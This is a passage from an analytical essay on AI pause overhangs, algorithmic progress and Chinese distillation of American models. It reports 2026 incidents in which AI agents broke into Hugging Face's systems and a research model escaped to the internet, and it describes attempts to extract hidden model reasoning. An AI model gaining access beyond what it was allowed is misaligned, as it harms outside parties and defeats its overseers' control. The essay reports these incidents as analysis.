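| Recombinant DNA | A temporary scientific ban in 1974 | Strict guidelines, and rules that are still tighter than before the ban |
| Nuclear power | Tighter safety rules | Higher costs |

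Only the land speed record fits the idea that a pause stores up a later jump. Engineers kept improving engines during the Second World War, and private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958. The first jet-powered record came in 1963, but even then the record did not quite return to its earlier trend, and it soon stalled again. The interruptions in cable and accelerators came from the technologies themselves. Heninger points out that advocates of nuclear power hope looser rules would make reactors about ten times cheaper, while extending the trend of the 1960s would make them a million times cheaper, which nobody expects.

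Heninger concludes that overhangs are uncommon, but his several hundred graphs are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Only technologies that had an outside interruption can show what happens after one, and he does not count how many of his did. In the one clear case, growth did speed up after the interruption. A LessWrong discussion, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, raised the US Navy between the world wars as another possible case. One participant replied that the other great powers' navies show no such pattern, and that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation.

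A reader of AI Impacts raised the more serious objection that AI may differ from most technologies. Most advance only as fast as research into the technology itself, so a pause stores up nothing. AI may depend mainly on compute, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone trains large models, so a pause could store up a jump.

Heninger argues that a pause would leave a smaller overhang because AI companies are among the biggest buyers of GPUs. If they stopped buying, chipmakers would invest less and the stock of GPUs would grow more slowly. The argument applies to a ban on all AI development, but much less to a limit on the size of training runs, since companies would still need chips to serve their customers.

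### A one-year freeze on run size

Suppose a government forbids any training run larger than today's largest for one year and then lifts the limit. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If a run on 100,000 GPUs takes three months, it uses 300,000 chip-months.

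If training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer that used 300,000 chip-months before a one-year freeze could use 1.5 million after it. Training compute can therefore jump at most fivefold when the freeze ends. If the leader's effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, that jump equals ln(5) / ln(15) = 0.59 years, or about 7 months of ordinary progress. The other 5 months come from better algorithms, which developers can use during the freeze in models of the permitted size. Only a ban on all new models would store up the full 12 months, and only if research continued at its old speed.

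A developer that released the whole factor of 5 would make seven months of progress in one step and end up where it would have been without the freeze. At the other extreme, it would resume growing at the old rate and stay seven months behind its old path. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman describes both models and guesses that the truth lies somewhere between them. To choose between them, he asks how much weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, a model trained with the same amount of compute in 2018 would have been. If it would have been only slightly weaker, compute matters most and a paused developer can catch up.

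There are several reasons to expect less than seven months:

- **Slower chip growth.** If training compute grows fourfold a year, the most that a freeze can release is worth 6.7 months. If it grows 2.5-fold, the figure is 5.5 months.
- **Chips in use elsewhere.** A run of 1.5 million chip-months needs 500,000 chips for three months, and many of those would be serving customers. A developer that could free only 250,000 would have to train for six months, or settle for a gain worth about 4 months.
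- **Lost experience.** Stein-Perlman argues that a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. After a freeze, engineers would have to solve the problems of a fivefold increase all at once.
- **Lost momentum.** Better models bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, produce useful data and speed up research. A freeze weakens all of these.

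For a jump to follow, the limit also has to end abruptly. Stein-Perlman lists several ways this could happen: the policy expires, a court strikes it down, or a rival's breakthrough alarms the government into repealing it. A limit that rose gradually would release the stored capacity in small steps.

A freeze on the size of training runs would not limit how many copies of a model could run. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's article estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs and that about 8 are enough to run it. On those figures, the training hardware could run about 1,250 copies. If the stock of chips grew fivefold during the freeze, the number of copies could too.

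### When rivals pause together or alone

People who oppose a pause often say both that it would cause a jump later and that it would hand the lead to a rival. Stein-Perlman notes that both effects depend on how quickly the paused developer can catch up. If it can catch up quickly, there is a large jump later, but it loses its lead only temporarily. If it cannot, there is no jump, but it never recovers the lost time.

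If a leader with 16 times the follower's compute freezes its run size for a year while the follower's compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the ratio falls from 16 to 3.2, and a 12-month lead shrinks to about 5 months. If the true lead is closer to the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average, the freeze erases it. The leader will have gained chips in the meantime and could regain much of the lead with one very large run, but the follower would be at its closest during the months that run takes.

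ChinaTalk expects that if only the United States slowed down, it would lose some of its lead but probably not all of it, partly because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new American models to copy.

In a joint pause, neither side falls behind as long as both comply, but each can see the other accumulating chips. After a year, either could start a training run five times the permitted size. The side that broke the agreement first could gain up to seven months of progress, and the other would need months to respond. As the pause goes on, each side becomes more tempted to break it and more afraid that the other will.

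Whether the follower catches up during a pause also depends on the form of the limit. Under a shared ceiling equal to the leader's current largest run, the follower can keep growing until it reaches that size. If its largest run is a sixteenth of the leader's and grows fivefold a year, that takes ln(16) / ln(5) = 1.7 years. Capping each country at its own current size would preserve the ratio, but the follower would have to agree to stay behind.

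Neither government seemed close to such a deal in September 2026. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reports that US House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China. It also quotes Chinese experts who see American talk of slowing down as another way to contain China.

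Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back the promise in February 2026, defending the decision with an argument about what happens when one developer pauses alone. In August, Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown that outsiders could verify.

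*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check how AI companies use their compute, and that companies move much of it from improving their models to serving customers and safety research. It estimates that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. In one illustration, the share spent on improving models falls from 64 to 19 percent. The companies would still have the chips, so returning to 64 percent would multiply the compute used for improving models by 3.4, worth about 5 months. Audits would at least let a rival see how large this reserve was.

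### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some training in 2026 after their models gained access to computer systems without permission. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most of the halts affected reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks in software environments.

| Developer | What stopped | For how long |
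|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks after the Hugging Face incident |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with most training running again by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |

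The dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11-day pause followed a separate incident in September, in which a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Anthropic had also left its training environments unchanged for about a month from April while it rebuilt the system behind them, but this was not a halt in training.

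These pauses were too short to test how large a stored jump could be. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, and it restarted its largest run 39 days later. At fivefold annual growth, its compute would have risen by about 19 percent in that time, equivalent to a little over three weeks of progress.

A laboratory can redirect its chips quickly. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra because early tests suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power given to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59.2 percent over the following week. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. A laboratory that can move chips to other work within a week can probably move them back almost as fast.

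Research also continued. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, though the company notes that its compute had also grown. This fits the assumption in the freeze example that algorithms keep improving while the largest runs are on hold.

Training resumed under more restrictions than before, which supports Heninger's point that restrictions tend to outlast a ban. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, and Anthropic kept some high-risk environments closed until staff could review them. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute it covers, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If monitoring added 20 percent to the compute for a whole reinforcement learning run, which is mostly inference, it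 would set OpenAI back by about three and a half weeks of progress, roughly as much as the 39 days could have stored up.

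## Algorithmic advances that make existing chips worth more

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using 480 custom-made chess chips. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested how much of that hardware a modern program would have needed. In 10,000 simulated games, Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, played slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. To imitate a slow computer, Hippke limited how many positions the program could examine, then used old speed tests to work out which machine could have examined that many.

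Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at about 68 million instructions per second. An ordinary desktop processor of 1994, the 100-megahertz Intel 486, could run 70 million. A desktop computer could therefore have matched the champion three years before Deep Blue did, if anyone had known how to write the program. At its largest, the gain from better algorithms was equivalent to 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

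Nobody played these games on a real 486, and Hippke gave the program more memory than such a machine might have had. The advantage also shrank on the slowest machines. Leela Chess Zero, a newer program built on a neural network, ran badly on old processors and needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach the same level. A better method may therefore add little to the value of a stockpile of old chips if it needs memory or speed they lack.

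### What a better method changes

A company can apply a better training method to all its chips at once. ChinaTalk puts China's compute at 2.8 million H100e, so a method that halved the computation needed for training could be worth as much as another 2.8 million H100e. That is more than four times Epoch AI's estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Satellite images and customs records would show no change, because the company would import no chips, build no data centres and use the same power as before.

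Some advances, such as better model designs or better data, reduce the compute needed for pre-training. Others improve the model after pre-training. For example, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1, released in 2024, to work through problems in steps. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that such models took less than 20 percent more training compute than the models they were built from.

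A developer can also use more computation each time someone runs the model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text when it reasoned at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that training and longer reasoning contributed about equally to the improvement. A country with few chips could therefore train a reasoning model with little computation but run it at full strength for only relatively few users.

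The price of using a model to reach a given benchmark score has also fallen, by 5- to 10-fold a year according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). Cheaper hardware and competition between companies account for part of that drop. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites the same study as estimating that algorithmic improvements account for about a threefold drop a year.

### Measuring progress at a fixed score

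Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how fast the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. But models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark, so a comparison over a long period has to combine many benchmarks.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They placed models and benchmarks on a single scale, on which a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. They then assumed that capability *C* depends on training compute *F* as follows:

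$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here *k* is how much capability extra compute adds, and *b* is the quality of the developer's methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b* / *k*). Ho and colleagues estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained several sizes with the same recipe. For frontier models Δ*b* was 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about sixfold, each year.

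The estimated gain is very sensitive to *k*, which was calculated from only twelve models. A lower *k* means that extra compute adds less capability, so better methods must explain more of the improvement. The Llama 2 models give a *k* of 0.20 and a fourfold gain, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and a gain of about twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

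The familiar threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It is lower partly because it covers 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training, so it leaves out reasoning models. Anson Ho, an Epoch AI researcher who worked on both studies, reviews the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He concedes that the older study wrongly assumed that all labs have equally good methods at any given time, which could have pushed its estimate well above or below the true rate. His best guess, counting all stages of training, is tenfold a year, and he puts the chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold at 80 percent.

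### Why catching up is faster

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper examines how quickly the cost of matching a capability falls once somebody has reached it, which is a narrower question than the rate of progress at the frontier.

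A MIRI researcher estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score on a combined benchmark index has fallen. For each of a series of scores, the researcher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold a year on a weighted average. The individual lines in the full post range from a twofold fall to a 30,000-fold one, because each depends on a handful of models.

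In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the result depended on Meta's Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers were widely thought to have made up for weak methods with large amounts of compute, so almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. When MIRI's researcher removed both models, the average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew the objection.

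Shah still thought the estimate was too high, because developers increasingly tune new models to the benchmarks and reasoning models shift some of the cost from training to use. But he agreed that threefold a year is too low an estimate for catching up.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
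| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, mostly pre-training | 6× | 1–50× |
| Anson Ho's best guess | All training compute | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× or 57× | 2–200× around MIRI's own forecast of 20× |

A follower knows that the goal is attainable, and often roughly how the leader got there. It can also train on the leader's outputs. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, warns that better algorithms may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than they extend the frontier. For example, if the best model took 10²⁵ operations to train, a developer can imitate it with far fewer, but using all 10²⁵ on imitation won't produce a better model.

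Suppose a follower never has more than a sixteenth of the compute that the leader spent on today's best model. If catch-up methods cut the compute needed to match that model 16-fold a year, the follower could match it in one year, compared with two and a half years at threefold. By then, the leader will have moved ahead at the frontier rate. The lag formula uses the leader's rate of advance, so an analyst who replaced the threefold rate with MIRI's 60-fold rate would wrongly shorten a 12-month lead to about 6 months.

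### Whether one idea can cause a jump

Reasoning models are the best recent evidence that a single idea can have a large effect. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating the scores of OpenAI's earlier models to their pre-training compute, and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, the likely basis of o1, would have needed to match o1's score. On a test of advanced science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Estimates for other tests and models varied widely around a factor of ten, which equals about ten months of growth at the rate assumed earlier.

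Reasoning helped most with mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers during training, and barely improved creative writing. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI compared showed essentially no improvement.

Progress across many benchmarks sped up without a sudden leap. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that its capability index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024, just as reasoning models arrived, would have been only slightly too low over the following year. The faster trend began some months before o1, so reasoning cannot fully explain it.

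Outsiders would need time to notice an acceleration. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a doubling in the pace of progress became detectable after two or three months. But their test also raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time when there was no acceleration.

The usual example of a follower making such a gain is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, notes that its final training run took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips. Meta had used 30.84 million hours on H100s for Llama 3.1, or 11 times as many. Josephson credits three techniques:

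- A mixture-of-experts design uses only part of the model for each piece of text.
- Multi-head latent attention compresses the record that the model keeps of earlier text.
- Mixed-precision training does some of the arithmetic with shorter, less exact numbers.

DeepSeek's achievement was real but less exceptional than the ratio suggests. Meta had released Llama 3.1 five months earlier, and at MIRI's median rate, the compute needed to match a model falls about threefold in that time. That leaves a factor of three or four to explain. If Shah is right that Llama was inefficient, that may account for much of it. DeepSeek's figure also covers only the final run, not the experiments before it.

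Most improvements are much smaller. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that frontier companies frequently find gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10 times. Thirteen gains of 1.2 times would roughly equal one tenfold gain, but only if they compounded fully.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the gains from separate algorithmic improvements don't simply multiply when combined. They changed one component of a small language model at a time and measured how much computation it needed to reach the same quality. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold efficiency gain, but using all the improvements together gave 7.9-fold.

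Small improvements explain little of the progress made since 2012. *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies a total gain of about 22,000 times by 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of 3,360 times, and traced 88 percent of that, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. The larger was the switch from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was Chinchilla scaling, a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data.

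Both changes helped mainly at large scale. In the experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a low level of quality and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the gap was 352 times. The Transformer had been public since 2017, and it became more valuable as developers bought more chips.

These experiments were small, and Anson Ho points out that the 2023 figure extrapolates from them by about five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for gains that grow with scale and found the effect negligible. Ho now gives the idea considerable weight but is wary of relying on one study.

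*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) offers a different explanation, attributing most of the gain in pre-training efficiency from 2019 to 2024 to larger and better-filtered text collections. Gundlach and colleagues credit data with no more than a threefold gain, but they didn't test this themselves. Ho thinks both data and scale matter. He notes that models improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Companies usually collect and filter data gradually, so gains from data seem less likely to arrive all at once.

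### What it costs to find a better method

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), also at MIRI, asked how many chips a developer needs to discover a better method. He listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek had built into their models and estimated the compute used to develop each one from the paper that introduced it. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. He concluded that American export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of new algorithms in rival countries.

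The Transformer shows that a valuable discovery can take little compute. Its inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight GPUs. A single H100 could perform them in about 11 hours at peak speed.

However, among innovations that needed significant computation, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, Barnett expects the typical innovation of 2028 to need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, which is still far fewer chips than China has.

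Barnett's figures cover only published experiments. They leave out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, and everything that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep secret. If a laboratory ran 50 experiments of the 2028 size at once to find one idea that works, it would need 50,000 H100s for research alone. That would strain a developer like DeepSeek but not OpenAI.

Josephson draws the opposite conclusion about export controls, arguing that a shortage of chips slows the discovery of the most valuable methods because their benefits appear only in large experiments. Multi-query attention, a technique that saves memory, attracted little notice in 2019 because researchers tested it mainly on small models. A laboratory with few chips might abandon such an idea or fail to see its value in somebody else's paper. Barnett's evidence is better on what a first discovery requires, but Josephson's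 argument matters more when deciding which discoveries to trust in an expensive training run.

### Research done by AI systems

If AI systems take over part of this research, new methods could arrive faster. There are early signs in programming. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. But this measures programming output, and more code does not necessarily mean better training methods.

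Forecasters of runaway acceleration focus on the returns to research. If doubling all the research ever done more than doubles algorithmic efficiency, AI systems that do research could improve themselves faster and faster. Ho says published estimates lie on both sides of that threshold. Progress faster than threefold a year makes a runaway more likely, while methods that need ever larger training runs make it less likely. He leans against a runaway, but puts about a 15 percent chance on a gain of something like 100,000-fold within one year.

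*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the limit in a simple formula:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Here *C* is capability, *A* the quality of the algorithms and *T* the training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips. The formula is deliberately extreme. The paper also suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up, and that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might search for other kinds of methods.

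Automating AI research would probably favour the side with more chips, because it could run more AI researchers and test more of their ideas. A country with few chips can now partly compensate by having many good scientists, but that would be harder if most of a laboratory's researchers were copies of a model running on its chips. Epoch AI also argues that millions of AI researchers may struggle to divide up their work and combine the results, which would limit the advantage of having more chips.

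### Whether the chip-poor or the chip-rich side gains more

A method that both sides use does not change the lead if it works equally well at every scale. But the side with fewer chips can now build models that previously required more compute than it had. If a rival fears one particular capability, such as the ability to break into military networks, the date when the other side reaches it may matter more than the lead.

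*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that progress shared across the field lets developers with little compute catch up in the long run. Scarcity may also help them because, as Barnett suggests, researchers with few chips have more reason to look for methods that need little compute. Published papers and open-weight models then spread these methods to everyone.

Methods that work better at larger scale favour the side with more chips, even when both sides adopt them on the same day. In one comparison by Gundlach and colleagues, which Ho cites, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer with 30 times the compute thus got about four times as much benefit from the same idea. Frontier companies can also keep their own discoveries secret, and they have more chips to run reasoning models for longer.

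On the evidence so far, the side with more chips probably gains more from the largest algorithmic advances, because those have depended on scale, while the side with fewer chips gains more from ways to match existing capabilities with less compute. A leader would worry most about an exception to this pattern, in which the follower finds a large gain first and keeps it secret.

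## Catching up by copying the leader

A follower can train its models on the outputs of the leader's models, repeat what the leader has shown to work, hire the leader's staff or steal its files. Because it doesn't have to discover every useful method itself, a forecast based on chips alone overstates its lag.

### What a follower can copy

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, testified to the US Senate that it is appealing because how advanced a model becomes depends heavily on how much high-quality data it trains on, and a strong model can generate such data automatically.

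Copying saves a follower the most compute on skills that the leader's model learned by reinforcement learning. The leader has to run many failed attempts for each good answer, while the follower collects only the good answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies now use more than half of their compute for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, so followers can avoid a growing share of the computation that leaders do.

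The size of the follower's model limits how much it can learn from the leader's. Epoch AI compared several models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition test, close to R1's 79.8 percent, while the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that chip controls also weaken distillation, because a country short of chips can't easily train large models.

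Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of skills severalfold, but not by the factor of ten that many Chinese laboratories would need. Part of its evidence is OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably several times smaller than the models they came from. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, though mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

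Developers can also copy a leader without access to its model. Knowing that something is possible helps. For example, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Laboratories also publish papers, their researchers talk and change jobs, and suppliers later sell other developers the datasets and practice tasks that the leaders bought first. ChinaTalk calls all of these methods, including distillation, "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind one another.

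Epoch AI doubts that the flow of ideas and staff gives followers much of an advantage, because both also flow from followers to leaders. American laboratories read DeepSeek's papers too, and they pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for price differences. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu continue to use far more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that copying has not saved them much research.

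### How much of the gap copying closes

ChinaTalk estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the United States, close to Epoch AI's average lag of seven months, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not copy American models. For the second figure, ChinaTalk relies on the Institute for Progress, which used evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1 to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months of lead that America's compute advantage should produce. Adding 6.5 months to the observed lag gives roughly 13 to 14 months.

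The total matches the 13 months predicted from the chips, but this is weak confirmation because the observed lag was public. Anyone estimating the value of distillation already knew roughly how large a gap they had to explain.

ChinaTalk's own adjustments are also hard to reconcile with the calculation. Its author thinks the true American lead is about two months longer than public models suggest, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months. The author also suspects that copying saves China more than 6.5 months, since distillation is only one form of it. Together, these adjustments imply that China would be at least 15 months behind without copying, but chips explain only 13. If the lag is nine months and the chip estimate is right, copying saves only four. For copying to save more, the US must have some other advantage, such as better methods, or effective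 compute must be growing more slowly than assumed.

An August report from the same institute has a similar problem. Fist and colleagues put the compute advantage at tenfold and the lead at eight months, and cite an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months, for a total of 15. At the growth rate implied by the institute's later estimate, a tenfold advantage is worth only about 11 months. Saif Khan, who co-wrote the report, told Hindustan Times in October that without distillation the gap, then put at three to six months, could almost double. The published figures therefore all imply that copying closes roughly half the gap, but they come from a small group of people and partly from an industry that wants government help against distillation.

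The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025 because each release follows a round of distillation. But a steady lag doesn't show that distillation is the cause, since two countries whose compute grows at the same rate will stay the same number of months apart even if neither copies anything.

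### If the leader slows down

ChinaTalk uses these estimates to consider what would happen if the United States slowed AI development without an agreement with China. In its first scenario, American companies accept limits on their inputs, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research.

How much copying shrinks the American lead depends on whether it closes a fixed share of the gap or a fixed number of months. The table below shows leads in months, calculated with the lag formula at the institute's implied growth rate.

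| US compute kept | US advantage | Lead without copying | Lead if copying closes half the gap | Lead if copying is worth 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16× | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 8× | 9.7 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| A quarter | 4× | 6.5 | 3.2 | 0 |

A fixed share is more plausible when the gap is small, because a developer gains little by copying a model only slightly better than its own. In that case, ChinaTalk's expectation that the United States would keep some of its lead holds even for a deep cut. A limit on automated research is harder to judge. Automation probably favours the side with more chips, so the United States would be giving up an advantage it has barely begun to use.

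The same ratios would apply if China doubled or quadrupled its chips. If copying closes half the gap, the first doubling shortens the observed lead by 1.6 months, half of what the formula predicts. Discovering uncounted chips would then shorten the lead by less than the chip count alone implies, as long as China keeps copying.

In the second scenario, American laboratories keep building but hold new models back longer for safety tests, say by six months. If Chinese progress did not depend on copying, Chinese models would still be 6.5 months behind the best American models but only half a month behind the public ones. If Chinese progress slipped by the full six months, Chinese models would be 12.5 months behind the best models and 6.5 months behind the public ones. ChinaTalk expects the gap with the best models to hold and possibly widen.

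Delaying releases to prevent copying works only if all the leading American companies wait, since one early release would give Chinese developers something to copy. Delays would also make the American lead harder to measure, because public models could look nearly equal while the real gap stayed the same or grew.

### The accusations of 2026

American companies and officials made increasingly serious accusations during 2026:

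- On 12 February OpenAI accused Chinese competitors of distilling its models. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, it alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and used disguised third-party routes to get round its restrictions.
- On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Toner says they used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and concentrated on programming.
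- On 23 April the White House alleged "industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation, as the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, records.
- In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies whose covert distillation amounted to theft.
- In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. 80,000 Hours attributes over 151 million of them to Alibaba, in three months.

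Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that in July Chinese officials defended distillation to their American counterparts as a standard technique. The officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no specific commitments. China has since begun to argue that banning distillation would be an unfair trade practice, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

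Distillation is common. Thorbecke (2026), in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, quotes Elon Musk telling a court that "generally all the AI companies" do it. The dispute is about scale, fake accounts and breaches of terms of service.

Anthropic's counts come from its own records, which outsiders cannot check. Thorbecke also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who thinks it is probably an exaggeration to treat every Chinese account on the grey market as part of a distillation campaign, because students and professors use that market too. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but a model could have learned to do that from chatbot text on the internet.

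Chinese documents are better evidence that distillation is widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and other records and found Chinese companies building software to automate it. But those records mostly concern smaller models for industry, so they provide little evidence about how the best Chinese models became so good.

### The tighter defences of autumn 2026

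Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to detect attempts to extract it. They have also moved to close a loophole, found in August, that exposed this reasoning. Testers whom OpenAI asked to recover hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses, and says its new measures may reduce its revenue by 5 to 7 percent.

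Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. At the earlier rate of about 36 million messages a month, a 90 percent cut would leave 3.6 million. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, or short pieces of text, per exchange. The Chinese companies would then still collect 36 to 90 billion tokens a month, or about 4 to 9 billion after a 99 percent cut. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion. A 90 percent cut alone would therefore not end distillation, although matching a current American model takes far more data, and answers without the reasoning are worth less.

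Programming ability is especially hard to protect from copying. ChinaTalk notes that a model working on a developer's computer has to show which files it edits and which tests it runs. A follower can record those steps, check the resulting code by running it, then do its own reinforcement learning.

The effect on Chinese models is still unclear. Tom's Hardware relays a report that DeepSeek is struggling with the new defences, and estimates that the Chinese lag, now three to six months, could grow to as much as nine. But Washington also restricted the rental of chips that autumn, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases for lack of them. A longer lag would therefore not show how much of the earlier progress came from copying.

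### Why copying rarely leads to overtaking

A follower that learns from a released model cannot start until the release, and then needs time to collect data and train. By then the leader has usually moved on to a newer model. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* compares this with the Soviet Union's attempts to copy American microchips one for one, which the historian Chris Miller blames for keeping the Soviets permanently behind.

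Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, seems to agree. In July he told staff not to distil other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but was unlikely to let the company surpass the leader. He also acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind because of the ban, which is some evidence that distillation works. His motives may have been mixed, since The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House.

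Copying can still bring a follower close enough to the leader that one discovery of its own puts it ahead. A distilled model may also beat its teacher at particular tasks if its developer trains it further. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argues that this is true of the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1.

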